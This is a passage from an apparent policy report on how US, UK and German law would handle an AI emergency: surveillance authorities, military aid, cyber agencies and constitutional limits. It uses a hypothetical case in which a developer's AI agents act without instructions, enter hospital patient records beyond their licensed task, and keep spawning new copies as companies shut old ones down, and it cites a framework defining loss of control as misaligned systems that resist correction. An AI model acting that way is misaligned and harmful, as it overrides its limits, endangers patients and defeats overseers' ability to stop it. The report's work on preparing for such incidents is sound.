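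Sometimes the agency itself lacks the information. Auditors found that 73 of the Department of Agriculture's 82 known uses of AI were missing from its cybersecurity tracking system, according to ExecutiveGov. If one of those systems malfunctioned, the department might not be able to tell investigators what it was running.

Companies may be even more reluctant to share information. Cantwell said in early 2026 that AT&T and Verizon had stopped the security firm Mandiant from giving her its assessments of their networks after Salt Typhoon. SC Media notes that AI companies still largely investigate their own incidents, which critics consider a conflict of interest. At a House hearing on 2 December 2026, Morgan Plummer of Americans for Responsible Innovation asked Congress to require incident reports and give independent evaluators access to the companies (Johnson, 2026, *House Dems foreshadow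 an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*). Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute replied that the government should first use the laws it has. But regulators can't enforce those laws when they don't know an incident has happened.

A civil lead would still make some records easier to obtain. Journalists and researchers can request an agency's unclassified documents under the Freedom of Information Act, as happened with the memo on the Guard, but properly classified ones are exempt. This advantage is limited because the law also exempts trade secrets and much of the security information that companies share with the government. In the hospital and water case, a reporter might get CISA's emails about the delayed warning but not the developer's logs.

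## Legal limits on monitoring domestic networks

Nobody can warn a hospital about AI agents until someone has seen what the agents are doing. In the United States, much of the evidence would be on private computers, and officials generally can't look at it without the owner's help, a suspected crime or a link to a foreign power. An AI system acting on its own inside the country may have no link to a foreign power, and it may turn out that no one committed a crime.

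### What responders would want to see

Different laws govern different kinds of evidence, and it also matters whether officials want it live or from storage.

| Evidence | What it could show | Main US law | Usual way to get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic data (which computers exchanged data, and when) | Where the agents are running and what they may attack next | The pen register statute for live data, the Stored Communications Act for past records | A court order, which is easier to get for live data |
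| Content in transit | Instructions reaching the agents | Wiretap Act | A wiretap order |
| Cloud accounts | Who rented the servers and what is on them | Stored Communications Act | A subpoena for the customer's name, a warrant for the files |
| Prompts | What a customer asked the model to do | Probably the Stored Communications Act | A warrant |
| Agent logs | The steps the agents took, including any that nobody requested | Depends on who ran the agents | The developer's cooperation or a warrant |

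The Fourth Amendment underlies all these laws. It bars unreasonable searches and usually requires a warrant. It protects people, so an AI agent has no rights under it, but the hospital, the cloud company and its other customers do.

In the 1970s the Supreme Court held that people lose Fourth Amendment protection for records they hand to a bank or a phone company. A report by the U.S. Senate (1986) warned that data held by an outside computer operator might be unprotected for the same reason, and Congress passed the Stored Communications Act that year. The Court narrowed the rule in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), which required the government to get a warrant for a week or more of a phone's location records.

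No court appears to have settled whether the Stored Communications Act covers prompts. The act protects data that customers send to public storage and processing services. Most AI services fit that description fairly well, so a cautious developer would wait for a warrant before handing over customers' prompts. If the developer's own agents caused the harm, as in the Hugging Face attack, the developer could hand over the logs without revealing any customer's data, though it might be reluctant to.

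### Why the foreign-power test fits badly

The line between foreign and domestic surveillance goes back to a 1972 case about a man accused of bombing a CIA office in Michigan, whose calls the government had recorded without a warrant. The Supreme Court ruled that the president needs a warrant to monitor domestic threats, but did not decide what the president may do about foreign powers. Congress addressed surveillance of foreign powers in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978.

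Under Title I of FISA, the government must show a special court probable cause that its target is a foreign power or an agent of one, and that the target is using the account or line in question (Congressional Research Service, *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal*, 2026). An "agent" has to be a person (statutory text in USLegal, *Agent of a Foreign Power Law and Legal Definition*). An AI agent is not a person, so officials would need to find a person or an organisation behind it.

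In the earlier calculation for the hospital and water case, the probability of an attack by anyone was about 45% once officials had seen the foreign traffic. If they thought there was a 60% chance that a foreign government was behind any attack, the probability that a foreign power was attacking would be 27%. Courts don't attach a number to probable cause, so a judge might or might not find that sufficient. But after the developer's logs showed that its agents had acted without instructions, the probability of a foreign attack would fall to about 1%. The government would lose its basis for the surveillance just as it learned that an AI system was acting on its own, and the agents might still be running.

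The attorney general can start emergency surveillance under FISA and apply to the court within seven days, but the target must still meet the same test as for a non-emergency order.

Section 702 of FISA is broader because its targets don't have to be foreign powers. It lets intelligence agencies require American communications and cloud companies to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad, without a separate court order for each target. ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) estimates 349,823 targets in 2025. Agencies could target a foreign customer who rented the servers, but not an American company whose agents had escaped, even if the agents were running overseas.

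Executive Order 12333, which President Ronald Reagan signed in 1981, governs most intelligence collection that FISA doesn't cover, mainly abroad. It defines foreign intelligence as information about foreign governments, organisations, people and terrorists. Intelligence agencies may use intrusive methods against an American company only if the attorney general finds probable cause that the company is an agent of a foreign power. The president can't easily use the order to bypass FISA within the United States, because the U.S. Code's *Interception and disclosure of wire, oral, or electronic communications prohibited* (2023) makes FISA and the criminal wiretap laws the "exclusive means" of domestic electronic surveillance.

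In 2004 Congress closed a similar gap by extending FISA to foreigners who were preparing terrorist attacks without any known group behind them. Officials told Congress they had never used this "lone wolf" power, and it expired in 2020. Congress could write a similar exception for AI systems, but that would involve a secret court in investigating what might be a software fault at an American company.

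### Ways to get evidence without a foreign sponsor

**Consent** is the simplest legal basis for monitoring. The Wiretap Act lets officials intercept a communication if one party agrees beforehand, and a hospital is a party to the traffic between the AI agents and its own computers. The hospital can't consent on behalf of the cloud company that hosts the agents.

The computer-trespasser exception, which Congress added in 2001, helps when the agents only pass through the hospital's computers on their way to a water utility. The hospital might not be a party to that traffic. Officials can still intercept it if they meet four conditions:

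- The computer's owner authorises it.
- They are conducting a lawful investigation.
- They have reasonable grounds to think the content is relevant.
- They collect only communications to or from the trespasser.

The computer trespasser exception is hard to apply when nobody sent the agents. Under the definitions on govinfo, an electronic communication is almost any transfer of signals or data, so the ban on interception seems to cover the agents' traffic. But a computer trespasser is "a person" who gains access without authorisation. Prosecutors could argue that whoever launched the agents is the trespasser, though this argument is more convincing for an attack than for autonomous misbehaviour. The exception also excludes anyone who has a contract for access to the computer. If the hospital had licensed the agents to schedule appointments and they had then entered its patient records on their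 own, their developer would probably not count as a trespasser.

Emergency disclosure fits an AI emergency better. The Stored Communications Act lets a provider give officials a customer's messages and records if it believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay. The cause of the danger doesn't matter. The hospitals would easily qualify, though an outage at a bank probably wouldn't. The provider can refuse, and officials would then need a court order unless the danger was urgent enough to justify a search without one.

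Officials can also require a provider to preserve its existing records for 90 days while they seek a court order. During a serious criminal attack on a computer, they can start collecting live traffic data before they have a court order if a senior official approves and they apply for the order within 48 hours.

The FBI can also get an ordinary search warrant without naming a suspect, as it already does to remove malicious code from private computers. A wiretap order is harder to get because a judge must also find that other methods have failed or would probably fail. The order lasts at most 30 days. Both become harder to justify if it turns out that nobody intended the harm, since most hacking crimes require intent. By then, however, officials would probably know whose AI agents were involved and could go to the developer directly.

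These routes would give responders most of what they need from known victims and companies. They are much less useful for finding copies of the agents on networks whose owners haven't noticed them. The FBI can't get a warrant to search every network in a state, and a military scan would raise the same legal problem as in *Dreyer*.

Voluntary sharing can fill part of that gap. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies monitor their own systems and share technical signs of an attack, such as server addresses, with each other and the government. It protects them from lawsuits if they follow its rules, which include removing personal information that they know is unrelated to the threat. The act defines a threat by its unauthorised effect on a computer system, so it should cover AI agents that nobody directs. It probably doesn't cover sharing a customer's complete prompts.

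### Section 702 and the sharing act in December 2026

Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, but collection has continued because the surveillance court approved another year of it in March and the law lets existing approvals remain in force until they expire. Sledge (2026) reports in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that the approval ends on 17 March 2027. Unless Congress acts, the government will then generally need an individual order under Title I for each target, and the foreign-power test will apply to people whom section 702 covers today.

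The expiry has had little visible effect so far. Clayton, the director of national intelligence, testified in November that collection had not fallen substantially, but said Congress should act soon in case companies stopped complying (Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*). The Congressional Research Service points out that the court can still enforce existing demands.

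The main dispute is whether agencies should need a warrant to search the collected data for Americans' communications. Some supporters of renewal want to attach it to the annual defence bill. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that this was still undecided on 18 November. Trump has said he opposes renewal without his elections bill.

The sharing act is in force until 11 December 2026. It has lapsed twice, once during the government shutdown of autumn 2025 and again in early 2026, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul wants any long renewal to include a free speech provision. The House version of the defence bill would extend the act through 2035 and add a definition of AI, according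 to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. Another short extension could come with a government funding bill, but talks on that bill were deadlocked in late November, according to Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026).

For the hospital and water case, the sharing act probably matters more than section 702, because it applies no matter who is behind the agents. Companies could still share information if the act lapsed, but their lawyers would have to check each disclosure against older laws. The Treasury's new clearinghouse for software flaws, Gold Eagle, also depends on the act's protections.

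### EINSTEIN

The government continuously monitors some domestic networks. CISA runs a system of sensors called EINSTEIN on the connections between federal civilian agencies and the internet. The first version recorded traffic data, the second compared traffic with the signatures of known attacks, and the third could block some of those attacks. CISA has started to replace parts of the system with newer tools.

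EINSTEIN avoids most of the legal difficulties because the agencies agree to it and notify their staff that the government monitors the network. It doesn't cover private hospitals, city water utilities or the commercial customers of cloud companies. In the hospital and water case, it could show whether the agents had also tried to enter the federal health department's systems, but not which hospital they would reach next.

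The law behind the wider programme also runs only until 11 December, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Passes Stopgap Funding Bill Extending Key Tech Programs*.

Extending EINSTEIN to private networks might achieve less than expected. In 2016, GAO checked 489 known flaws in common software and found that the system's signatures covered only 29. EINSTEIN also missed the SolarWinds intruders in 2020. AI agents that write new code for each target would also be hard to recognise by signature.

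### The bulk telephone records programme

The National Security Agency began collecting Americans' phone records in bulk in October 2001, weeks after the attacks of 11 September. The records showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. President George W. Bush authorised the programme in secret and renewed it every few weeks. From 2006 the surveillance court authorised it instead, renewing it about every 90 days. The public learned the details only in 2013, from documents leaked by Edward Snowden. Bulk collection ended in November 2015.

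The programme lasted 14 years, although every authorisation was short. Each renewal was probably easy to justify, because nobody outside a small group could challenge it and officials could always point to a continuing threat.

Overseers were also slow to discover how the agency was using the records. In 2009 the government told the court that the agency had been checking new records each day against a list of 17,835 phone numbers. Only 1,935 of those numbers met the court's standard of suspicion.

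The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, reported in 2014 that it had found no case in which the programme made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. Three of its five members concluded that the law didn't authorise the programme, and a federal appeals court agreed the next year. The other two members disagreed about the law and wanted to keep the programme with more safeguards. Supporters valued it as a quick way to rule out a domestic link to a foreign plot.

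Under a narrower replacement, phone companies kept the records and the agency asked for those connected to its targets. The agency still received data it had no right to. It deleted three years of records in 2018 and stopped using the system in early 2019. According to the board, this version cost $100 million and twice produced information the FBI didn't already have.

### The domestic blind spot

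Foreign hackers know that American intelligence agencies face stricter rules at home, so they often rent servers in the United States. General Paul Nakasone, who then led both the National Security Agency and Cyber Command, told senators in March 2021 that adversaries could set up on an American provider, do their work and leave before anyone got a warrant. The SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange intruders had both used servers in the country. AI agents could move faster, perhaps renting a new server every few minutes. Japan responded to a similar worry with a 2025 law that lets its government analyse some international traffic.

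Foreign surveillance helps find American victims. ODNI reports that in 2025 the National Security Agency revealed 24,487 American identities to other agencies that asked for them, up from 12,873 in 2024. The increase came from a single report on foreign attempts to break into vital infrastructure. If a foreign state were directing the agents, the FBI could learn from a report like that which hospitals to call.

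Civil-liberties groups can reply that the government's blind spot on domestic networks is smaller than it sounds. Private companies discovered and reported the SolarWinds and Exchange intrusions. Cloud companies can already see the servers they rent out, so the government needs a faster way to ask them for help more than it needs to monitor those servers permanently itself.

Monitoring everyone would also produce many false alarms. Suppose officials scan 10 million computers, 1,000 of which contain the agents. A test that catches 99% of infected machines and wrongly flags 0.1% of clean ones would flag 990 infected computers and about 10,000 clean ones. About ten innocent owners would come under suspicion for each real case.

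The government's record is another reason for caution. Goitein (2026) told Congress that the FBI had failed to track all its searches for Americans in section 702 data, so the true number may be much higher than reported. Even so, the reported number fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, which suggests that stricter rules had some effect. In a letter that appears in Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public*, advocacy groups complain that past searches covered protesters and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, and warn that AI makes it cheaper to analyse Americans' data on a large scale.

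The court's March 2026 ruling remains secret. The court reportedly objected to search filters that let analysts reach Americans' communications without the required approvals. Clayton and the attorney general had to publish the ruling or a summary by 13 September but had published neither by 27 October, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*.

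The security argument therefore justifies quicker court orders and emergency contacts at cloud companies, but it is much weaker support for standing surveillance of private networks.

### Limits for monitoring in an AI emergency

If Congress allowed wider monitoring during an AI emergency, it would need to set limits beforehand. The limits proposed here are based on the history above, and the exact periods are only illustrative.

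The purpose of monitoring should be to find and stop the agents and to identify their victims. Officials should not be able to search the data for tax fraud or immigration offences, but they could still act on evidence of an immediate danger to someone's life.

A first order might last 72 hours and be renewed for a week at a time if officials showed new evidence that the agents were still active. The phone records programme suggests that renewals alone are a poor safeguard, so the power should also end after 30 days unless Congress votes to extend it.

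Deletion is harder because investigators may not know at first which traffic matters. Agencies could delete data about uninvolved people within 30 days and give the court a sealed copy of anything investigators might need to establish the cause. That would preserve the evidence without leaving it in a database that analysts could search for other reasons.

A judge should approve monitoring of domestic networks in advance, or within 48 hours if lives are in danger. In a 1972 ruling, the Supreme Court suggested that Congress could write different warrant standards for domestic security. Congress could let a judge approve a search based on the danger and the technical traces left by the AI agents, without requiring the government to identify a suspect or a foreign power. The order should still name the networks or the type of traffic involved, and a lawyer with a security clearance should argue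 against the government.

Later disclosure would let the public judge whether the monitoring was worthwhile. Within 180 days, the government could publish the court's opinion, the number of networks monitored and the findings, and notify the networks' owners. Officials have already missed a similar deadline, so the law should bar any further use of the power until they publish.

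## The United Kingdom: military aid and a cyber centre inside an intelligence agency

In the United Kingdom, as in the United States, civilians normally lead the response to emergencies at home and the armed forces help them. The biggest difference is that Britain's main cyber responders work for GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, which intercepts foreign communications and breaks codes.

### How a civil body gets military help

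Under military aid to the civil authorities (MACA), a civil body such as a council or police force asks for help, a defence minister approves it, and the civil body keeps the lead. The UK government expects the civil body to have first ruled out other options, such as borrowing staff from its neighbours or hiring a company. The civil body must also lack the capability it needs, or be unable to provide enough of it in time. These criteria do not depend on what caused the emergency, and ministers can waive them in a catastrophe.

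Approval for military help can be quick. If ministers agree on the help at a meeting of COBR, the government's emergency committee, and a defence minister is there to accept it, nobody has to send a separate ministerial request (UK government's *Headquarters Standing Joint Command UK*). Local commanders can also act without prior approval when lives are in immediate danger, much as American commanders can. The civil body receiving help normally pays, although the Ministry of Defence can waive the charge. The ministry keeps no forces in reserve for this work, so help isn't guaranteed.

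Military doctrine released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) says the armed forces are no longer a "last resort" and should be ready to help early. This is hard to reconcile with the rule that officials must exclude other options before using the military. Officials could probably satisfy both by putting a military team on standby while they look for a company that can do the work.

Civil bodies made between 123 and 157 requests for military aid a year from 2016 to 2019, and 550 in 2020, the first year of the pandemic, according to Statewatch's *UK deployment of armed forces in support of civilian authorities*. An AI emergency would need rarer skills than most of that work did. A closer comparison is the military counter-drone unit that carried out 13 tasks under Military Aid to the Civil Authorities (MACA) between 2022 and September 2025, several of them for police forces (UK Defence Journal's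 *UK details anti drone unit support for police events*).

### The legal basis, and how it differs from American law

Many deployments of military aid to the civil authorities (MACA) rest on common law and the royal prerogative, the powers ministers hold without a statute. The Emergency Powers Act 1964 also lets defence chiefs order troops to do "urgent work of national importance", and governments have used it to replace striking firefighters. Helping a hospital restore its records might well qualify.

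The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 goes much further. It lets ministers make emergency regulations if an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security, and existing law is inadequate. Damage to human welfare includes disruption to health services, water and communications, so the hospital and water case would qualify whatever its cause. Ministers could use the regulations to deploy troops, requisition property and probably close a data centre. The regulations lapse after seven days unless both Houses of Parliament approve them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones. No government appears to have used this power, even during the pandemic.

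Britain has no equivalent of the Posse Comitatus Act. Soldiers on a MACA task have no special police powers but, like anyone else, they can use reasonable force to prevent a crime or make a citizen's arrest. After the Manchester Arena bombing in May 2017, almost 1,000 soldiers guarded important sites so that armed police could patrol elsewhere. The police stayed in charge.

If police wanted to seize a server, an English search warrant could authorise specialists to go with them and help under a constable's supervision. A military specialist could probably fill that role, whereas US law generally bars soldiers from taking a direct part in seizures. The British system is therefore more flexible, but it relies more on ministers and police chiefs to limit what soldiers do. British judges have no statute like the one Breyer applied when he ordered troops in Los Angeles to stop doing police work,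 though a court could still stop soldiers from doing something they had no legal power to do.

### Why the National Cyber Security Centre belongs to GCHQ

The government set up the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in 2016 by merging GCHQ's information security arm with several smaller teams. George Osborne, the chancellor who announced it, wanted to build on GCHQ's expertise, which was the deepest in government. GCHQ also had information about foreign hackers that a new civil agency would have had to request.

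The NCSC has no statute of its own, so its legal functions are those of GCHQ under the Intelligence Services Act 1994. GCHQ may intercept communications and interfere with equipment, but only for national security, economic well-being or the fight against serious crime. It may also advise on protecting information, and a 2016 amendment made clear that this advice can go to any organisation or to the public. The three purposes don't limit the advisory function, so the NCSC can help a hospital before anyone knows whether there has been an attack.

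The NCSC and the police sort incidents into six categories, which they introduced in 2018.

| Category | Typical harm | Who usually leads |
|---|---|---|
| 1. National emergency | Sustained disruption of essential services, with severe consequences or deaths | Ministers through COBR, with the NCSC coordinating the work |
| 2. Highly significant | Serious effects on central government, essential services or much of the population | NCSC |
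| 3. Significant | Serious effects on a large organisation or local government | NCSC |
| 4. Substantial | Serious effects on a medium-sized organisation | NCSC or police |
| 5. Moderate | Effects on a small organisation | Police |
| 6. Localised | Effects on an individual | Local police |

An incident's category depends on the harm it does, not on who caused it. As an incident gets worse, the lead moves up to ministers but never passes to the armed forces. The NCSC handled 429 incidents in the year to August 2025, of which 204 were nationally significant, and the number rated "highly significant" rose by 50% (HSToday's *UK Cyber Threat Landscape 2025*).

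When the NCSC leads, it coordinates and advises, but it can't order victims to disconnect their networks or fine them for poor security. The Government Cyber Action Plan of January 2026 deliberately keeps technical authorities such as the NCSC apart from the officials who own the risk and enforce the rules, according to Digital Forensics Magazine's *UK Cyber Action Plan Briefing Paper* (2026). The NCSC has also promised not to pass a victim's confidential information to the data protection regulator without asking for consent. This promise probably makes companies more willing to call the NCSC, but they can ignore its advice.

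### What WannaCry revealed

The WannaCry ransomware attack of May 2017 was the NCSC's first major test. The National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament, found that the health department had a plan for a cyberattack but had not tested it locally. When the attack came, it was not immediately clear who should lead the response. Hospitals reported it to different bodies, including the local police, and staff who had lost their email used WhatsApp on their own phones. NHS England, which runs the health service in England, took charge at about 4 p.m. by declaring a major incident under its ordinary emergency plans. That evening a security researcher stopped most of the spread by registering a web address he had found in the malicious code.

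The NCSC sent experts to help, but its secret intelligence doesn't seem to have determined how the first day went. The health service needed a known leader and a working phone list. It also managed without being told publicly who was behind the attack, since a minister did not publicly blame North Korea until October.

The NCSC's intelligence access should be more useful when the warning comes from a secret source. Its staff can read GCHQ's reports and write the public advice within the same organisation, which could avoid some of the delay that secrecy causes between separate agencies. GCHQ still has to decide what it can release, and outsiders can't easily check how much time this arrangement saves.

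### Trust and software flaws

The main worry about the arrangement is that GCHQ's two jobs conflict. In November 2018 Ian Levy, then the NCSC's technical director, and a GCHQ colleague suggested that messaging companies could secretly add an investigator to an encrypted chat. Apple, Google, Microsoft and WhatsApp were among 47 signatories of a letter opposing the idea. Levy called it a hypothetical starting point for discussion, but he was one of the people companies were supposed to trust for security advice. For similar reasons, an AI developer might hesitate to send its customers' logs to the NCSC.

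GCHQ also has to decide whether to report a newly found software flaw or keep it for spying. Under a process it published in 2018, its default is to disclose the flaw. The NCSC's chief executive chairs the senior committee that oversees these decisions but reports to GCHQ's director, so the committee is less independent than it looks. The investigatory powers commissioner, a former senior judge, reviews how the process works. In 2019 the NCSC reported BlueKeep, a Windows flaw that could have spread much as WannaCry did, and Microsoft fixed it. This is good evidence that GCHQ gives up some valuable flaws, but outsiders cannot tell how many it keeps.

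On balance the arrangement seems to work well for advice, partly because the NCSC has little power over the people it advises. If Parliament gave it power to inspect or punish companies, the doubts about its independence would become much more serious. Lack of capacity may be the more immediate problem. In 2018 Parliament's national security strategy committee praised the NCSC but warned that demand for its help was outstripping its resources.

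### The AI Security Institute and the National Cyber Force

The AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests advanced models and researches how to control them. Its budget is about eight times that of its American counterpart, according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). In an emergency, it could help work out what the AI agents were trying to do and which model they were using. The NCSC may be less equipped to do this. But the institute has no legal power to demand a developer's logs or stop a model, and it normally works with developers by agreement.

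Its role in an emergency is also vague. When asked in March 2026 how the government coordinates preparations for loss of control, a minister pointed to the institute's research (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). Research is useful, but it doesn't establish whom officials should contact in an emergency. The institute has also raised doubts about prevention, telling Prime Minister Andy Burnham in a November letter that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems (The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

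The National Cyber Force carries out offensive cyber operations. The Ministry of Defence and GCHQ have run it jointly since 2020, with staff from the Secret Intelligence Service. It could try to disable servers abroad if ministers approved. The law they would use generally requires the operation to serve national security or another of GCHQ's purposes, but doesn't require a foreign power to be behind the threat. Britain therefore has a clearer legal route than the United States for acting against AI agents that nobody directs, although international law still applies. Interfering with equipment in Britain normally needs a warrant approved by both a minister and a judicial commissioner. In urgent cases the commissioner can review the warrant up to three working days later.

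### The first day of a loss of control incident

Suppose the hospital and water case happened in England, and new copies of the agents kept appearing as companies shut down the old ones. No published plan appears to assign the work for this kind of incident, so the table is inferred from each body's normal job.

| Body | Likely work on the first day | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals and water companies | Keep patients safe, run pumps by hand, disconnect systems | They can't reach the agents' servers |
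| NCSC | Connect the separate failures and send out technical advice | It can't give orders |
| National Crime Agency | Trace who rented the servers | It needs a suspected crime, and foreign help abroad |
| AI Security Institute | Study the agents' behaviour and ask developers to search their logs | Developers can refuse |
| Cabinet Office and COBR | Settle who leads and what to shut down | They have no tested power to stop a model |
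| Armed forces | Send specialists and transport on request | The right people may be busy |
| National Cyber Force | Disable servers abroad | It needs approval and a way in |

COBR would have to settle at its first meeting which department should lead on the agents. Britain assigns a lead department to every risk in its National Security Risk Assessment, according to the UK government's resilience plan of July 2025. The health department would lead on hospitals and the environment department on water, but neither would be an obvious choice for the agents. The Cabinet Office could lead, since it already runs COBR and is now responsible for AI policy.

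Britain faced a milder version of this uncertainty in November 2026, when a cyberattack made the Department for Work and Pensions take some services offline. Burnham said on 30 November that the attackers had used AI tools, but the authorities had not yet determined who they were. The department could protect its systems without knowing who had attacked them, as the health service did in 2017.

### Gaps in powers and ownership

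The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, concluded in September 2025 that "the UK Government does not have the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis" involving AI (Whittaker, *Preparing for AI Emergencies*). This is slightly too strong, because the Civil Contingencies Act could probably supply such a power. But officials would have to draft the regulations during the emergency and show that existing law was inadequate. An order would also do little if the model ran on American servers. A power written in advance, with a clear test for using it, like the one California is considering, would be faster.

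CLTR returned to the subject in February 2026 with a report on how the government could govern loss of control. Gruetzemacher cites it as a study of gaps in British governance. He also cites a related CLTR framework that names three conditions for loss of control: the system is misaligned, it resists correction, and it has enough power to do harm. The framework helps show why it is hard to assign responsibility, since someone would need to watch all three conditions at once. The AI Security Institute studies the first two, while the third depends on what hospitals, utilities and government departments allow AI systems to control.

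Mengesha and colleagues found that no body is responsible for working out which capabilities the whole government would need in an AI crisis. The risk assessment also leaves out emerging risks more than two years away. Mengesha and colleagues consider the government's separate test of its 23 emergency response capabilities the only current route for preparing for a sudden AI crisis. A minister said in February 2026 that a separate AI risk register does include loss of control (Parallel Parliament).

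### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Burnham abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology in July 2026. AI policy and the AI Security Institute went to the Cabinet Office, while cyber policy went to the culture department (The Record's *Andy Burnham signals continuity on UK cyber policy* (2026)). Putting the institute closer to COBR should help in an emergency. But an incident involving AI agents is also a cyber incident, and the officials responsible for AI and cyber policy now work in separate departments, while the NCSC remains in a third organisation.

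The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would extend existing rules to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT. It would also let ministers give directions to regulated companies on national security grounds. That might allow a minister to make a British data centre cut off the agents, though the bill doesn't appear to regulate AI developers as such. Organisations would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. The bill was not yet law on 1 December, and a new National Cyber Action Plan was due the following week.

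The case for covering suppliers is strong. In June 2024 ransomware hit Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for London hospitals, and the hospitals postponed more than 10,000 appointments. King's College Hospital later said a delayed blood test had contributed to a patient's death.

Wider emergency planning is also under review. In April 2025 the government updated the Amber Book, its guide to managing crises centrally, and it has asked for views on the Civil Contingencies Act before a review in 2027. According to Elbalad News, the House of Lords National Resilience Committee still found in November 2026 that many crisis plans were out of date and poorly suited to several crises at once. The committee wants a cabinet minister whose only job is resilience. Such a minister could settle who is responsible for AI emergencies, but would need authority over departments that already have their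 own ministers.

The government is also revising its secret "War Books", which it last updated in 2004, and plans its largest home defence exercise in decades for 2027 (Defence Online (2026)). The exercise, Albiston Shadow, will test the response to hybrid attacks, which combine methods such as sabotage and hacking. If the players know from the start that a hostile state is responsible, they won't practise choosing who leads the response when the cause is unknown. The organisers could easily fix this by including a failure that looks like part of the attack but turns out to have been caused by a company's own AI agents.

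## Constitutional limits in Germany, France and Japan

Germany, France and Japan all put civilians in charge of emergencies at home, but they limit the armed forces in different ways. In Germany the limits depend mainly on how severe the disaster is, and in France on whether a civil authority has asked for troops. Under Japan's new law on military cyber operations, they depend on whether an organised foreign actor is responsible. None of the three countries appears to have published a rule on who leads an AI emergency, so this section applies their general emergency and cyber law.

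### Who leads in Germany, and when the army may act

Germany's 16 states run most of the police and disaster relief, so a district or a state interior ministry would normally lead the initial response. The federal interior ministry oversees the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), the Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA) and the Federal Police. These bodies share information with the armed forces (Bundeswehr) through the National Cyber Defence Centre, which has no command over them.

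Under Article 87a of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, the Bundeswehr may "deploy" for purposes other than defence only where the Basic Law expressly permits it. A new exception therefore needs a constitutional amendment, whereas Congress can create exceptions to the American Posse Comitatus Act by ordinary statute.

| Provision | What must be happening | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Article 35(1) | One public authority needs another's help, without coercion of anyone | The authorities involved |
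| Article 35(2) | A natural disaster or "particularly grave accident" in one state | The state asks and the defence ministry agrees |
| Article 35(3) | The same, endangering more than one state | The whole federal cabinet |
| Articles 87a(4) and 91 | A danger to the existence or democratic order of the country or a state, which the police can't contain | The whole federal cabinet |
| Article 115a | An armed attack on Germany, or the immediate threat of one | The Bundestag (parliament), by a two-thirds majority, with the consent of the Bundesrat, which represents the states |

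Article 87a(4) lets troops protect civilian property and fight organised insurgents who carry military weapons. AI agents with no human rebels behind them would be unlikely to count as insurgents, so Article 35 matters most in an AI emergency.

### Three rulings on hijacked aircraft

The Federal Constitutional Court interpreted Article 35 in cases about a 2005 law that let the air force shoot down hijacked planes. According to the Bundestag's research service, these rulings largely shaped the debate about using the Bundeswehr within Germany.

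Germany's Federal Constitutional Court voided the power to shoot down aircraft in 2006. It held that killing innocent passengers to save people on the ground violated the passengers' dignity, and that Article 35 did not allow specifically military weapons. The court's *Authorisation to shoot down aircraft in the Aviation Security Act void* (2006) explains that the dignity objection did not apply to unmanned aircraft. Deleting an AI agent would not raise that objection either, though shutting down a server that keeps patients alive might raise a similar one.

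In 2012 the judges of the court's two halves, called senates, met together to settle a disagreement between them, and they dropped the complete ban on military weapons. The Federal Constitutional Court (2012) set strict conditions instead:

- The event must be on a catastrophic scale. A danger does not qualify just because a state's police can't cope with it.
- The accident must already have begun, and catastrophic harm must be about to follow "in all probability". Troops can't deploy earlier as a precaution.
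- Troops and military weapons are a last resort.
- If more than one state is in danger, the whole cabinet must decide, however urgent the case. It can't delegate the decision to one minister.

The judges also held that a catastrophe can count as an "accident" even if somebody caused it on purpose. A severe enough AI emergency could therefore qualify whether it began as an attack, a fault or autonomous misbehaviour. The drafters of Article 35 were thinking of the North Sea flood of 1962, but the court saw no reason to limit the article to dangers they had foreseen. Lost patient records would probably not amount to a catastrophe, but a failure of hospital systems that was about to cause many deaths might.

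One judge, Reinhard Gaier, dissented because he saw the separation of soldiers and police as a basic lesson of German history. In 2013 the court applied the joint ruling and struck down a clause that let the defence minister decide alone in urgent cases (Federal Constitutional Court, *Application for judicial review submitted by Bavaria and Hesse*, 2013). Bavaria and Hesse had brought that case in 2005, so judicial review took about eight years. Politicians could act faster, because the Bundesrat can demand the end of a deployment under Article 35(3) at any time, and either chamber can end one under Article 87a(4).

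### Technical help and the Anhalt-Bitterfeld disaster

Most of what the Bundeswehr could usefully do in an AI emergency would not count as a "deployment" under Article 87a. The Federal Constitutional Court held that the article limits the forces only when the state uses them to interfere with people's rights, which includes threatening or intimidating them. Purely technical support is ordinary assistance between authorities under Article 35(1).

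For example, an air force pilot may guide a lost aircraft as technical help. Once officials determine that somebody means to use the aircraft as a weapon, the same interception becomes a deployment and needs the proper decision, according to the Federal Constitutional Court. A software team's case is somewhat different, because restoring a willing hospital's records doesn't threaten anyone, even if a foreign state erased them. The distinction between technical help and deployment would matter if the team wanted to enter a cloud company's server without permission.

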